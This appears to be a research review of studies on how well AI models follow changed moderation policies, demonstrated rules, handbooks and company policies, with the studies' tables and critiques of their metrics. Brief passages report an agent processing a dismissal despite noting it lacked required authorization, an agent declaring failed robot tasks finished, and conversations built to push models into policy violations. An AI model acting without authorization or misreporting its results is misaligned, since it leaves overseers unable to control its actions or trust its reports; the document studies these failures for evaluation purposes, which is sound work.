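
### Moderation habits that survive a new policy

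When a model fails a policy swap, it may favor its usual decision too strongly for the new policy to change it. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) tried to measure this in *Alignment Inertia*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B whether to remove or allow 500 health claims and 500 posts, many of which were offensive or hateful. They first asked without a policy to find each model's prior, then added a looser or a stricter policy.

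Their main measure, the override success rate, covers only some of the items. It is the share of the model's original removals that become approvals under a looser policy, or the share of its original approvals that become removals under a stricter one. The researchers call the remaining share "alignment inertia". Llama changed 69% of its removals under the looser health policy but only 10% of its approvals under the stricter one, which looks like strong resistance to stricter rules.

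However, the measure assumes that the new policy requires a different decision for every one of these items. It often doesn't. The stricter health policy still allows claims with mainstream support, and the looser one still removes claims that contradict scientific consensus. According to the study's own table of correct labels, a model should often keep its original decision:

| New policy and type of item | Correct response to the policy | Llama changed | Mistral changed |
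|---|---|---|---|
| Looser, offensive posts | change to "allow" | 67% | 82% |
| Looser, hateful posts | keep "remove" | 23% | 55% |
| Stricter, harmless posts | keep "allow" | 37% | 51% |
| Looser, partly true health claims | change to "allow" | 85% | 87% |
| Looser, false health claims | keep "remove" | 61% | 64% |
| Stricter, false health claims | change to "remove" | 17% | 83% |
| Stricter, true health claims | keep "allow" | 6% | 63% |

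In the rows where the model should keep its decision, every change is a mistake, but the override success rate counts it as a success. Under the stricter health policy, Mistral's rate is 67% and Llama's is 10%, partly because Mistral removed most of the true claims it had originally allowed. The published rates imply that about 60% of the health claims Llama had allowed were true, so Llama was right to keep allowing them.

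The problem is even clearer after fine-tuning. Barreto and colleagues trained Llama further on posts labeled under the stricter policy. Among posts that Llama had originally allowed, the fine-tuned model removed only 5% of the harmless ones, down from 37% with the policy in the prompt alone. It still removed 75% of the hateful ones and 79% of the offensive ones. This is close to what the policy requires, but the override success rate fell from 48% to 21%, and the researchers describe the result as a substantial worsening.

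Some of the inertia is real. Llama kept removing a third of the offensive posts that the looser policy allows. It also still allowed 83% of the false health claims it had originally allowed, even though the stricter policy requires removal when in doubt. But Llama may have failed to identify those claims as false. A model that misclassifies a claim as having mainstream support can apply the policy faithfully and still allow it.

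Offensive posts would make a better test, because the looser policy allows them and the stricter one forbids them. Researchers could then give each post a paired score without deciding which of the model's original answers the new policy should have changed.

### Asking for the wrong answer

A policy swap can confuse two failures, because a model may ignore the new policy or may be unable to do the task under either policy. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, separated them by using tasks that models know well. Each input came with a standard instruction and a non-standard one:

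- For a multiple-choice question, choose the right option, or choose a wrong one.
- For a short text, say whether it is positive or negative, or give the opposite label.
- For an arithmetic problem, give the answer, or give twice the answer.

They then counted how often a model fell back on the usual task. The failure rate is the share of a model's correct answers under the standard instruction that stayed the same under the non-standard one. If a model labels 80 of 100 reviews correctly and keeps the true label for 60 of those 80 when told to reverse it, its failure rate is 75%.

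The researchers tested five Qwen3.5 models with reasoning switched off, using three wordings of each instruction. The table shows one dataset for each task:

| Model size (parameters) | Reading questions: correct | Reading questions: fell back | Film reviews: correct | Film reviews: fell back | Arithmetic: correct | Arithmetic: fell back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70% | 96% | 82% | 94% | 9% | 61% |
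| 2 billion | 81% | 98% | 85% | 84% | 6% | 22% |
| 4 billion | 91% | 81% | 89% | 37% | 48% | 20% |
| 9 billion | 93% | 25% | 90% | 50% | 78% | 5% |
| 27 billion | 95% | 4% | 92% | 9% | 97% | 18% |

The film reviews are the simplest case because they have only two labels, so a model that doesn't fall back must give the opposite label. Paired accuracy is therefore roughly the standard accuracy multiplied by the share of reviews on which the model doesn't fall back. Paired accuracy is about 5% for the smallest model and 84% for the largest, although their standard accuracies differ by only 10 points.

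On the other tasks, a low failure rate doesn't always show that a model followed the rule. A model can miss the correct sum by making a mistake, without doubling anything. The 2-billion-parameter model solved only about 11 of the 180 arithmetic problems under each wording, so its rate of 22% is based on very few cases. On a question with four options, a model that picked at random would fall back 25% of the time, the same rate as the 9-billion-parameter model on the reading questions.

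The wording of the instruction had a large effect on models of intermediate size. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57% across the three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47 points. The model must have obeyed at least one wording nearly always and ignored at least one most of the time, so a tester who tried only one wording could have concluded either that it follows the instruction or that it ignores it.

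*Absurd World*, by Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026), changes the rules of a familiar game instead of the instruction. Models read a description of a penalty shootout with five shots on each side and had to name the winner. Under one altered rule, a team scored by missing the net, but finding the winner still required only counting.

The two reasoning models in the study and Gemini 2.5 Flash were right every time under all seven versions of the rules. Average accuracy across all 14 models fell from 96% under ordinary rules to 91% under rules where misses scored. Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, fell from 81% to 48%.

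Two teams that score equally often also miss equally often, so a tie remains a tie when misses count. With random shots, about 25% of matches are ties, so a model that always used the ordinary rule would answer about 25% correctly under the altered rule. Gemma answered 48% correctly, so it used the altered rule at least some of the time.

Adding three worked examples lowered the average from 91% to 78% when misses scored, and from 96% to 85% under the ordinary rules. Albright and colleagues suggest that the examples may interfere with applying the rule. But they drew both the examples and the new question from the half of the matches that models had found hardest, while the test without examples used all the matches, so harder questions may account for part of the drop. The drop also isn't specific to unfamiliar rules, since it occurred under the ordinary ones too.

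### One changed field in a customer's record

For an AI agent that issues refunds or changes bookings, the answer is an action. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, by Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), mainly tests fast "System One" models, which choose an action from a list in one step without writing text. The researchers asked each model to choose the next action and, separately, to answer factual questions about the same situation.

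Some of the situations come from an airline's and a retailer's customer service, where the agent has to follow a written policy. The researchers edited one field of a customer's record so that the policy required a different action. In the shop's case, this would be like changing the delivery date so that a request on day 25 becomes a request on day 15. They edited a fact rather than the policy, and they also made irrelevant edits as a control. There were 83 such sets in customer service. The same test in a household game edited the latest thing the agent had observed:

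| Model | Changed its action after a relevant edit: household game | Changed its action after a relevant edit: customer service |
|---|---|---|
| Eikos-27B | 84% | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79% | 57% |
| OpenAI Decisions | 64% | 41% |
| Torchcast-27B | 59% | 40% |
| Clef-27B | 91–96% | 22% |

These models correctly answered every factual question about the edited customer records, except for one model that answered 99.5% correctly. Clef could thus report what the record contained, but it chose the same action as before in 78% of the customer-service sets. Eikos did best, and it never changed its action after an irrelevant edit in customer service. OpenAI Decisions changed its action after 20% of the irrelevant edits in the household game, so some of its changes after relevant edits there may also be due to instability.

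Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests why a model might know a fact but fail to act on it. They generated situations with four rules in a fixed order, and the model had to apply the first rule whose condition held. JEV, a commercial model, chose the right action 79% of the time from the full history of events and 100% of the time from a short list of the facts. When a simple program applied the rules to JEV's own answers about the facts, it was right 99.6% of the time. JEV therefore had trouble gathering scattered facts and applying the rules to them at the same time. The customer-service failures may have the same cause, but this experiment didn't use those records.

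The same models did well when the rules changed. In a text game whose instructions state unusual cooking rules, Clef followed the rules in 99% of situations, Qwen3.8-27B in 96% and JEV in 93%. The game is simpler than an airline's policy, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows that a model can pass a test that changes the rules and still miss a changed fact. A tester therefore needs both kinds of edit.

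### Training with contradictory labels

The design can also serve as a training method. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, describe a model with 9 billion parameters that reads a policy and a post and outputs 1 or 0 to show whether the policy covers the post. They trained it on the same posts with contradictory labels:

1. They wrote a moderate policy for each of seven subjects, such as hate speech, harassment and drug sales.
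2. They wrote four more versions of each policy, ranging from very permissive to very strict.
3. For some of the subjects, they made three to five small changes to each of the five versions, such as removing one group from the list of those the policy protects. This produced about 15 to 25 policies per subject.
4. They labeled the same posts under every policy and trained the model on all the combinations.

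Suppose a post breaks 12 of 20 policies. A model that has memorized the post but ignores the policy can get at most 60% right, by always answering that the post breaks the policy. It has to use the policy to score higher.

With the strict and permissive versions, a model could still take a shortcut by comparing how offensive a post seems with how strict the policy sounds. The small changes in step 3 make this harder. Removing one protected group leaves the policy sounding just as strict but reverses the correct label for posts that attack that group.

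The table gives F1 scores for CoPE, for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and for the better of two models with built-in policies, LlamaGuard3 and ShieldGemma:

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Best model with a built-in policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, internal test | 91 | 87 | 80 |
| Toxic speech, internal test | 90 | 75 | not reported |
| Sexual content, internal test | 89 | 82 | 85 |
| Self-harm, internal test | 88 | 88 | 78 |
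| Harassment, internal test | 73 | 30 | 52 |
| Hate speech, outside benchmark (Ethos) | 84 | 84 | 83 |

The team that built CoPE also evaluated it. The two lead authors work at Zentropi, which released the model, and the other four did the work at Stanford. The internal tests used posts and policies kept out of training, but the test labels came from the same process as the training labels. CoPE may therefore have learned how that process tends to interpret policies, an advantage that GPT-4o didn't have.

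Ethos is an external benchmark, but it doesn't test whether a model adapts to the policy it is given. Models that always apply their built-in policy scored almost as well on it as CoPE. The researchers had already labeled the same posts under opposing policies for their internal tests, so paired accuracy on those tests would be more informative.

Song and colleagues give more direct evidence on whether contradictory labels help. In the last stage of training PolicyShiftGuard, they used pairs of prompts with the same image, one with a policy that blocks it and one with a policy that allows it. Besides training the model to give each correct answer, they added a penalty that compares the two:

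penalty = max(0, *m* − (*s*_block − *s*_allow))

Here *s*_block is the model's score for answering "block" when the policy blocks the image, *s*_allow is its score for the same answer when the policy allows it, and *m* is the margin by which the two scores should differ. A model that gives "block" the same score under both policies receives the full penalty *m*, even if one of its answers is right.

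Before this stage, the 7-billion-parameter model had an average F1 of 72.9. Training on the pairs with the penalty raised it to 76.9, but training on them without the penalty lowered it to 59.2. In this case, contradictory labels alone didn't make the model better at following policies. With the full method, the Policy Shift Score rose from 57.5 to 70.4 on new policies but fell from 83.1 to 73.8 on familiar ones.

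### When the expected answer is doubtful

Edited policies can read unnaturally. Users seldom ask for the wrong answer to a reading question, and a policy that blocks images of landscapes because they don't show an identity card is odd as a safety rule, though it makes sense for a bank's upload form. A model may treat such an instruction as a mistake, as Hermes-4 did when it continued in French after being told to translate into Russian. Testers can avoid much of this problem by choosing two policies that real organizations might have, such as refund limits of 21 and 30 days.

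Labels are another weakness, because AI models often help produce them. For PolicyShiftGuard, three models answered questions about each image, such as whether it shows a recognizable face, and a program applied each policy to the majority answers. For CoPE, a GPT-4-based system labeled every post under two differently worded versions of a policy, and people reviewed only the posts on which the labels differed. If the system gave a post the same wrong label under both versions, nobody checked it at this stage.

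Wrong labels lower paired scores more than average accuracy, because a model gets a pair right only if both its answers match the labels. Reviewers judged 95% of the PolicyShiftGuard labels to be reasonable. If the other 5% were wrong and randomly distributed, a model that followed every policy perfectly would have an average accuracy of 95% but get only about 90% (0.95²) of the pairs right.

Some apparent inertia may also be reasonable caution. A platform's operator might tell a model to leave up posts with slurs, and the model's developer might have trained it to be wary of such requests. If the developer's rules rank above the operator's, refusing to adapt could be correct. We can't tell from the study by Barreto and colleagues whether caution explains Llama's decisions on hateful posts, since the looser policy also required their removal. Caution about harmful content would not explain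 why Llama kept false health claims under the stricter policy, or why the small Qwen models failed on film reviews and arithmetic.

An agent can also delay an action out of caution. GPT-6.1, which Li and colleagues included as a reasoning model for comparison, did best in most of their tests but was weaker in customer service. When the correct step was to use a tool, typically to make a change the customer had just confirmed, it replied to the customer instead 16.7% of the time. The benchmark takes its correct actions from conversations that ended successfully, so it counts these replies as errors. A tester could find out whether GPT-6.1 was being careful or ignoring the policy by adding a clause that makes one confirmation sufficient. If the model then makes the change, the policy controls its behavior, and the original wording left room for caution.

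## Carrying a demonstrated rule into a new situation

An agent that operates a computer or a robot can copy a whole sequence of actions, including where to click and what to type. Suppose an employee of the online shop records a video of handling three requests in the returns queue. Only the first qualifies for a refund, so the employee clicks "approve", "refuse" and "refuse". An agent that watches the video and is then given the same queue can get every decision right by repeating the clicks, without working out the policy.

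If the queue holds three new requests and only the second qualifies, the same clicks get two of the three decisions wrong. If the shop has also switched to software with a different layout, the copied clicks may not hit a button at all. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ICLWorld*, tested agents in all three situations:

| Test | What changes |
|---|---|
| Replay | Nothing. The agent faces the case in the demonstration |
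| Resample | The case is new, but the application or robot is the same |
| Relocate | The goal and the rule stay the same, but the application or robot is unfamiliar |

### One goal, three rules

ICLWorld has 160 tasks. In 110 of them the agent uses web applications or a desktop, and in the other 50 it controls a simulated robot with two arms. Each task has one goal and three versions of a rule for reaching it, such as these:

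| Goal | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy up three song titles | All capitals | All lowercase | Capitalize only the last letter |
| Open a safe cell on each Minesweeper board | Lowest sum of neighboring clues | Most unopened neighbors | Closest to the upper-left corner |
| Put four blocks into a box in order | Red, yellow, blue, green | Red, green, blue, yellow | Green, blue, yellow, red |

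The agent receives the rule either as a written description or as a video of a person applying it. The video never states the rule, so the agent has to infer it. A program then checks the final state of the application or the robot's surroundings against the version of the rule that the agent received. The researchers built all 30 environments and recorded all 630 videos themselves, so the models are unlikely to know the rules from training.

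As a no-rule control, Liu and colleagues gave three of the models only the goal. The models succeeded on 2.7% to 8.1% of 37 computer tasks and on none of 17 robot tasks. The six successes in 111 computer runs were all lucky. One model, for example, opened the first safe Minesweeper cell in reading order, which on all three boards was also the cell closest to the upper-left corner. The models' habits therefore can't explain their much higher scores when given a rule. The control doesn't test for copying, though, because the models had no demonstration to copy.

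A model can earn partial credit without being shown the rule, so partial scores also need to be compared with scores from a run without the teaching material. In *MMCL-Bench*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) taught models new rules and procedures through images and videos. On one group of tasks, GPT-5.4 with reasoning completed 37.5% with the teaching material and none without it. But it still met 41.4% of the individual scoring criteria without the material, compared with 79.3% with it.

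### When the case changes

Liu and colleagues could compare replayed and new cases on 13 computer tasks, using rule C. The table shows how many of the 13 each model completed:

| Model | Video: same case | Video: new case | Text: same case | Text: new case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 13 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 11 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
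| Kimi K3 | 11 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 9 | 2 | 7 | 7 |

With video demonstrations, the four weaker models completed 84.6% of the tasks in the demonstrated case and 46.2% in a new one. The two strongest, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, fell from 100% to an average of 88.5%. With written rules, the six models together succeeded 51 times on the old cases and 50 times on the new ones, so the new cases don't seem to have been inherently harder.

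Comparing video with written rules also helps explain the high replay scores. In the demonstrated case, the weaker models had 44 successes with video and 30 with text. In new cases, they had 24 with video and 28 with text. A video of the same case contains the finished answer, which a written rule doesn't, and this advantage disappears when the case changes. The two strongest models show a smaller version of the same pattern, with 26 successes with video and 21 with text in the demonstrated case, and 23 with video and 22 with text in new cases. Some of their perfect replay scores may also come from copying.

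Liu and colleagues conclude that the weaker models largely repeated the demonstrated actions. Some may instead have inferred a rule that fits only the demonstrated case, such as "approve the request at the top of the queue". Success rates can't distinguish between these explanations, but the failed runs could. An agent that copies will retype the song titles from the demonstration, while one that inferred the wrong rule will change the new titles incorrectly.

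With only 13 tasks, each one changes a model's score by 7.7 percentage points. All six models attempted the same tasks, so a few unusual ones could affect every model's result. Across the six models, the 95% confidence interval for the drop with video runs from 17 to 44 points. For text, it runs from a drop of 19 points to a gain of 18, so the test can't rule out a noticeable change in text scores. All 13 tasks were also easy. On the longer computer tasks, the video shows only the step where the rule matters, so there is no complete demonstration to replay.

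### When the application changes

Liu and colleagues also moved the agents to applications with a different layout, navigation and visual style for 37 computer tasks. The average for the two strongest models stayed at 77.0% with video and fell from 73.0% to 70.3% with text. These models could evidently apply the rule without relying on how the original screen looked.

The weaker models did better in the unfamiliar applications. Kimi K3's score rose from 16.2% to 35.1% with video and from 18.9% to 35.1% with text. Liu and colleagues suggest that some of the new applications were easier to navigate. A change in score can therefore reflect the application rather than how well the agent understood the rule. The text condition again serves as a control, because the agent can read the rule instead of inferring it from the old screens.

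Whether a rule was given as text or video mattered most when the final result didn't reveal the rule. Across all the models and both kinds of task, scores were 9.6 points higher with text than with video for rules about which procedure to follow, and 4.5 points higher for rules about which items to select. For rules about formatting, scores were slightly higher with video. A recording of someone selecting three invoices shows which ones they chose but not why, and several reasons may fit. People completed every task before its release, which shows that the tasks are possible, but not that each video contains enough information to determine its rule.

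### How consistent is an agent across the three rules?

Passing all three versions of a task is a stricter form of the paired accuracy used in policy swaps. The table shows the results on the 37 computer tasks with video, plus the highest score that each model could have had under all three versions:

| Model | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | All three | Highest possible for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
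| GPT-6 Astra | 48.6% | 48.6% | 75.7% | 37.8% | 48.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.7% | 27.0% | 21.6% | 16.2% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 29.7% | 24.3% | 8.1% | 8.1% | 8.1% |

Liu and colleagues overstate GPT-6 Astra's inconsistency when they point out that its 37.8% is half its rate under a single rule, the 75.7% it scored under rule C. Astra passed only 18 tasks (48.6%) under its worst version, so it couldn't have passed all three versions on more than 18. It passed all three on 14. If its successes under the three versions had been independent, it would have passed all three on only about seven. DeepSeek passed all three versions of every task it completed under rule C.

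There is still a case for testing several versions of a rule, though it is weaker. A tester who used only rule C would credit Astra with 28 tasks, but Astra failed 14 of these under at least one other version. However, a failure under rule A doesn't mean that the agent ignored it. Some versions are harder to carry out, and some depart further from what a model would do anyway. In the number puzzle 2048, for example, models did far better with a rule to maximize the score than with a rule to keep the largest tile in a corner. A tester could learn more by checking what the agent did when it failed. An agent that received rule A but did what rule C requires probably relied on habit, while one that got halfway through rule A probably had trouble with the task.

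### Identifying a rule and carrying it out

Before an agent took its first action, Liu and colleagues copied its context into a separate session and asked a multiple-choice question about the rule there. The answer never reached the agent doing the task. With video rules, the results for GPT-6 Astra across all three versions were:

| Tasks | Identified the rule | Completed the run |
|---|---|---|
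| Computer | 97.3% | 57.7% |
| Robot | 98.0% | 19.6% |

GLM-5.3-Flash answered every question about the robot tasks correctly but completed 5.9% of the tasks. The three models in this test succeeded after a wrong answer in no more than 6% of cases.

On the robot tasks, much of the gap comes from physical control. In one run, Astra had to put four blocks into a box in a certain color order. It identified the order correctly and started with the right block, but the block didn't settle into place. After several attempts to pick the block up again, Astra gave up and reported that it couldn't correct the position. It gave up in 76% of its failed robot runs, so it usually recognized that it had failed. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, declared the task finished in 56% of its failed runs.

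Poor physical control can't explain the failures on a computer, where the agent only has to click and type. Trouble later in a long task can't explain most of them either. The scoring program gave a failed run partial credit if the agent got some of the rule-dependent work right. In a separate set of runs with rule C, 73% of Astra's failed computer runs earned no credit, perhaps because the agent never reached that work or didn't save it.

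A correct answer to a multiple-choice question is also weaker evidence of understanding than it seems:

- The options tell the model what kind of rule to look for. A model that watched someone edit song titles might not notice the last letter until an option mentioned it.
- A model may be able to pick the right option without the video, by judging which one sounds like a deliberately odd rule. The same question without the video would show how often this happens.
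- The question makes the model think about the rule. The agent doing the task never saw the question, so it may have started clicking without working out the rule at all.

The results therefore show that the model could recognize the rule from the context when asked, but not that the agent had the rule in mind while acting and failed to carry it out. Describing a new case and asking for the correct final result, such as the three new song titles, would better separate knowing the rule from carrying it out. The model would have to apply the rule to a case the video doesn't show, but wouldn't have to operate the app.

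Other studies find similar gaps but don't attribute them to a single cause. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied agents that move through simple grids described in text. The relevant information often appeared more reliably in the agents' reports and internal activity than in their behavior. Okcu and colleagues caution that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure. Li and colleagues compared models' answers about customer records with their actions and report several causes, including distraction by irrelevant details and failure to choose the next step. In their household game, the model JEV interpreted the situation almost perfectly. Telling it the next sub-goal improved its score by 16 points, but no amount of extra factual information produced that gain.

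### Clicks, colors and coordinates that don't fit

A raw recording of a task mixes the steps that matter with details specific to that occasion. Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026), in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, tested whether the layout of a recording helps an agent use it. Claude Sonnet 4 edited presentations in Google Slides with no demonstration, with a numbered list of recorded actions, or with the same actions grouped under headings such as "Select title element". Each task ran three times and counted as passed if at least two runs succeeded.

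On 43 tasks with vague descriptions, such as "make this slide look more professional", the model passed 76.7% with no demonstration, 86.0% with the list and 90.7% with the grouped version. The improvement from no demonstration to the grouped version was statistically significant. The model passed only two more tasks with the grouped version than with the list, so the evidence that grouping itself helps is weak. On 42 tasks with precise descriptions, no kind of demonstration made a significant difference.

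One vague task suggests how grouping actions might help. The model was asked to make a title and subtitle consistent. It succeeded in all three runs with no demonstration, in two with grouped actions and in none with the list. The list mixed steps for the title with steps for the subtitle, and the model confused them.

Grouping didn't help when the demonstration's details were wrong. In two of the precisely described tasks, the demonstration contained coordinates or colors that didn't match what the task required. The model succeeded in all three runs without a demonstration and in none with one, whatever the format. These two tasks help test whether the model can adapt a demonstrated procedure. Success on most of the other tasks doesn't show this, because they came with a recording of the right procedure for that very task. The study covers one model and one application.

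Developers can try to remove the opportunity to copy. Ding, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *UI-Mate*, trained a computer-use agent to work from demonstrations and noticed that it might learn to copy the next recorded step without looking at the screen. They took three precautions:

1. They removed screen coordinates from the demonstrations, so the agent had to find each button itself.
2. They left minor steps such as scrolling out of the training demonstrations, so the agent had to supply them.
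3. They included training cases in which the demonstration partly conflicted with the screen or had nothing to do with it.

A demonstration then raised the agent's success rate from 17.2% to 35.4% on 33 long office tasks. Each demonstration showed a stronger agent completing the same task, so this was a test of replay, and Ding and colleagues say the gain isn't evidence of transfer to other tasks. They also recorded demonstrations of 45 related but different tasks and tried ten in a pilot. These helped overall only after the researchers repeated part of each demonstration to match the number of items in the new task, and the results were still unstable. In the shop's case, this would mean giving the agent a video of eight returns because the new queue has eight.

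A demonstration can also distract an agent from what is happening. In *V-ICAL Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents videos of games and simple control problems. In some navigation games, agents with a video were more likely to treat a failed move as successful, even though the screen showed otherwise. Agents without a video noticed the failure more often and changed course.

Fan and colleagues also varied the written rules and the video separately. With brief rules, adding a video raised Seed-2.0-Lite's score from 29.9 to 37.0 out of 100. With detailed rules, it scored 37.2 with or without the video. The video's effect on the three other models varied when the rules were brief, but changed their scores by less than two points when the rules were detailed. The detailed rules evidently supplied much of the information the agents could use from the videos.

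An audit of three models found that they picked up and used the rules of a game demonstrated in a video in 70% to 84% of cases, but the demonstrated strategies, such as when to wait or which target to choose, in only 14% to 32%. Another AI model judged this from the models' behavior, and people who checked a sample agreed with 95% of its judgments. The judgments don't establish that a model learned a rule from the video, since it might have known the game already.

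### When a demonstration adds little

Demonstrations hardly helped GPT-6 Astra in several tests with robots. In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran it on 42 simulated tasks. It scored 38.0 out of 100 without a demonstration, 39.9 with a visual one and 35.2 with a written record of a robot's movements. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) also reports no overall improvement from a single demonstration.

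These results leave open whether Astra can learn from demonstrations. In a pilot study in *VICTR* (2026), demonstrations helped Astra less than they helped a model trained specifically for robots. The study used demonstrations with different object positions and prohibited direct replay. *VICTR* proposes that demonstrations helped Astra less because it can already plan what a task requires from the instruction and the scene. In ICLWorld, by contrast, the goal doesn't specify the rule. Astra completed none of 17 robot tasks without the rule and three with a video of it. A test of learning from demonstrations needs tasks that the agent can't work out from the goal alone.

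Records of an earlier success can also help in ways that success rates don't measure. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026), a robot had to press an elevator button. Such records cut the average time by 58% to 63%, even when the robot started 10 to 100 centimeters from the original position. Had the robot copied the old movements exactly from a different starting point, it would have missed the button. The comparison included only 18 trials of one simple task.

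### How different should the new situation be?

A new case may differ from the demonstration only slightly, so a single "new situation" score can hide where an agent fails. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, defined four levels of difference. They count the original layout as preserved if the demonstrated movement would still work when a robot repeated it exactly, which gives testers a practical way to identify cases that copying can solve. The table shows the average success of four robot models on real robots, as judged by people:

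| Robot's situation | Example: making tea | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Same objects and layout | The tea bag is where it was in the video | 42% |
| Same objects, new layout | The tea bag is somewhere else | 42% |
| Different object of the same kind | Loose tea replaces the tea bag | 39% |
| Object that works differently | Matcha powder needs mixing, not steeping | 29% |

Exact copying already fails after the first change, but success rates didn't fall until the robot had to achieve the same result in a different way. The best model, XSkill, fell from 56% at the third level to 29% at the fourth. The researchers had trained these models on many paired videos of people and robots, then on ten demonstrations of each test task, with equal training at every level. The steady results at the first three levels may therefore reflect practice with such changes. Without the ten demonstrations, no model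 succeeded on more than 13% of unfamiliar tasks in simulation.

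## Compliance with long policies and published specifications

Companies usually give a model its rules as a written document, which can run to more than a hundred pages. AI developers also publish detailed specifications for their own models. Researchers use the word "compliance" for three different situations:

- The specification is in the prompt. The shop pastes in its refund policy, and the model can read the 21-day limit while it decides.
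- The specification shaped training. The developer trained the model to behave as a document requires, but the document isn't in the prompt.
- Only the judge sees the specification. Another model compares the answers with a document that the tested model has never read.

If the policy is in the prompt, a tester can delete it and rerun the test as a no-rule control. A tester cannot delete a specification from a trained model, so the nearest substitute for that control is a model from another developer. If only the judge has the document, a high score can show that the model's behavior agrees with the document, but not that the model followed it.

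### Invented rules in the prompt

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench, a benchmark of 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks that puts the rules in the prompt. The contexts include the legal system of a fictional country, manuals for new products and the rules of new games. Experts invented the content, altered real content, or chose material too obscure or recent for models to know well.

Each task has a list of yes-or-no criteria, 16.6 on average, and a model solves the task only if it meets all of them. The table shows the share of tasks solved by some of the ten models, with GPT-5.1 as the judge:

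| Model | All tasks | Applying stated rules | Finding patterns in data and simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 23.7% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 19.0% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 17.2% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 17.7% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 13.8% | 8.0% |
| Average of all ten | 17.2% | 17.3% | 11.8% |

*Ask Before You Answer* (October 2026) gives 28.1% as the best reported result, also from GPT-5.1. This result used an added procedure in which the model writes down what the context requires, then checks and repairs its answer. These models date from 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 may do much better.

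Without the context, the solve rate was below 1%. Habit therefore can't explain the solved tasks, but it could still explain many of the individual criteria that models met. If a model had an independent 75% chance of meeting each criterion by habit, it would solve only about 0.8% (0.75¹⁷) of tasks with 17 criteria. In MMCL-Bench, GPT-5.4 similarly met many criteria without the teaching material but completed none of the tasks in one group.

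For the same reason, a low solve rate doesn't mean that a model disregards most of the context. A model that met each of 17 criteria 92% of the time would solve about 24% of the tasks, roughly GPT-5.1's score. In *ContextGuard*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, solved 9.6% of the tasks and missed three criteria or fewer in 48.3% of the tasks it failed.

A model could also meet some of the criteria by copying. One criterion requires a film's production budget as given in a source, which a model can find and repeat. About half of the tasks build on earlier ones in the same conversation, so earlier answers could serve as demonstrations. However, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced about 17,500 of the benchmark's requirements to their origin and found that only 2.0% were implicit in an example, while 71.6% were stated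 explicitly in the task or context. Only 0.4% were impossible to derive from the context, so missing information can't explain many failures.

Dou and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. Of GPT-5.1's failures, 55.3% involved ignored context and 61.5% involved misused context. These figures add up to 116.8%, so at least 16.8% of its failures involved both. Across the ten models, the share with ignored context ranged from 55% to 66%, and the share with misused context from 60% to 66%.

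Models that solved more tasks tended to ignore context in a smaller share of their failures, while the share with misused context hardly varied. Because better models fail less, they still misused context on fewer tasks overall. GPT-5.1 failed this way on about 47% of all tasks, and Doubao 1.6, one of the weakest models, on about 55%. Better models could therefore be better both at finding the relevant rules and at applying them.

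### Handbooks of up to 124 pages

Unlike CL-bench, in which the model writes an answer, *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that have to act. It gives them 65 office tasks in areas such as insurance, logistics and human resources. The agent can use email, chat and other company software, and its workspace contains a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The request is short, for example to deal with the day's email according to the handbook.

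Experts wrote ten handbooks by adapting real policies from their industries. For each task, the researchers then changed details such as who may approve a request, how much money needs approval and how long a document remains valid. An agent that relies on a remembered policy will make mistakes wherever that policy differs from the task's handbook. Panavas and colleagues contrast this with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark with a few pages of policy for each industry. All the tasks in an industry share that policy, so a model could learn it from repeated exposure.

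An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, and 28% of the criteria check that the agent avoided forbidden actions. The best model, Claude Fable 5, passed 36.2% of its attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 23.5%. Many attempts failed narrowly. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 21.9%, but would have passed about 46% if one failed criterion were allowed.

Because the rules were altered, an agent that meets every criterion is unlikely to have done so by habit, though ordinary office habits could satisfy many of the criteria individually. There are few worked examples to copy, but agents can still follow the nearest instruction instead of the handbook. In one task, only two named people could authorize a dismissal, and a different person, a vice president, ordered one by email. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, searched for the required authorization, noted that there was none, and processed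 the dismissal anyway.

In some tasks, following the handbook is incorrect because an email from its author has legitimately changed a procedure, so the agent also has to work out which source takes precedence.

### Company policies in longer conversations

Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025), in *PluralisticBehaviorSuite*, tested shorter policies in conversation. GPT-4.1 wrote 300 policies for assistants in 30 industries. One policy might forbid a school's assistant to edit students' essays, which most models would readily do. The policy was in the prompt, and the researchers tested 1,100 prohibitions that a judge could check from the conversation alone. The table shows the rate of clear violations:

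| Model | No policy, one request | Policy, one request | Policy, ordinary conversation | Policy, conversation designed to cause a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.3% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.7% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 76.8% |
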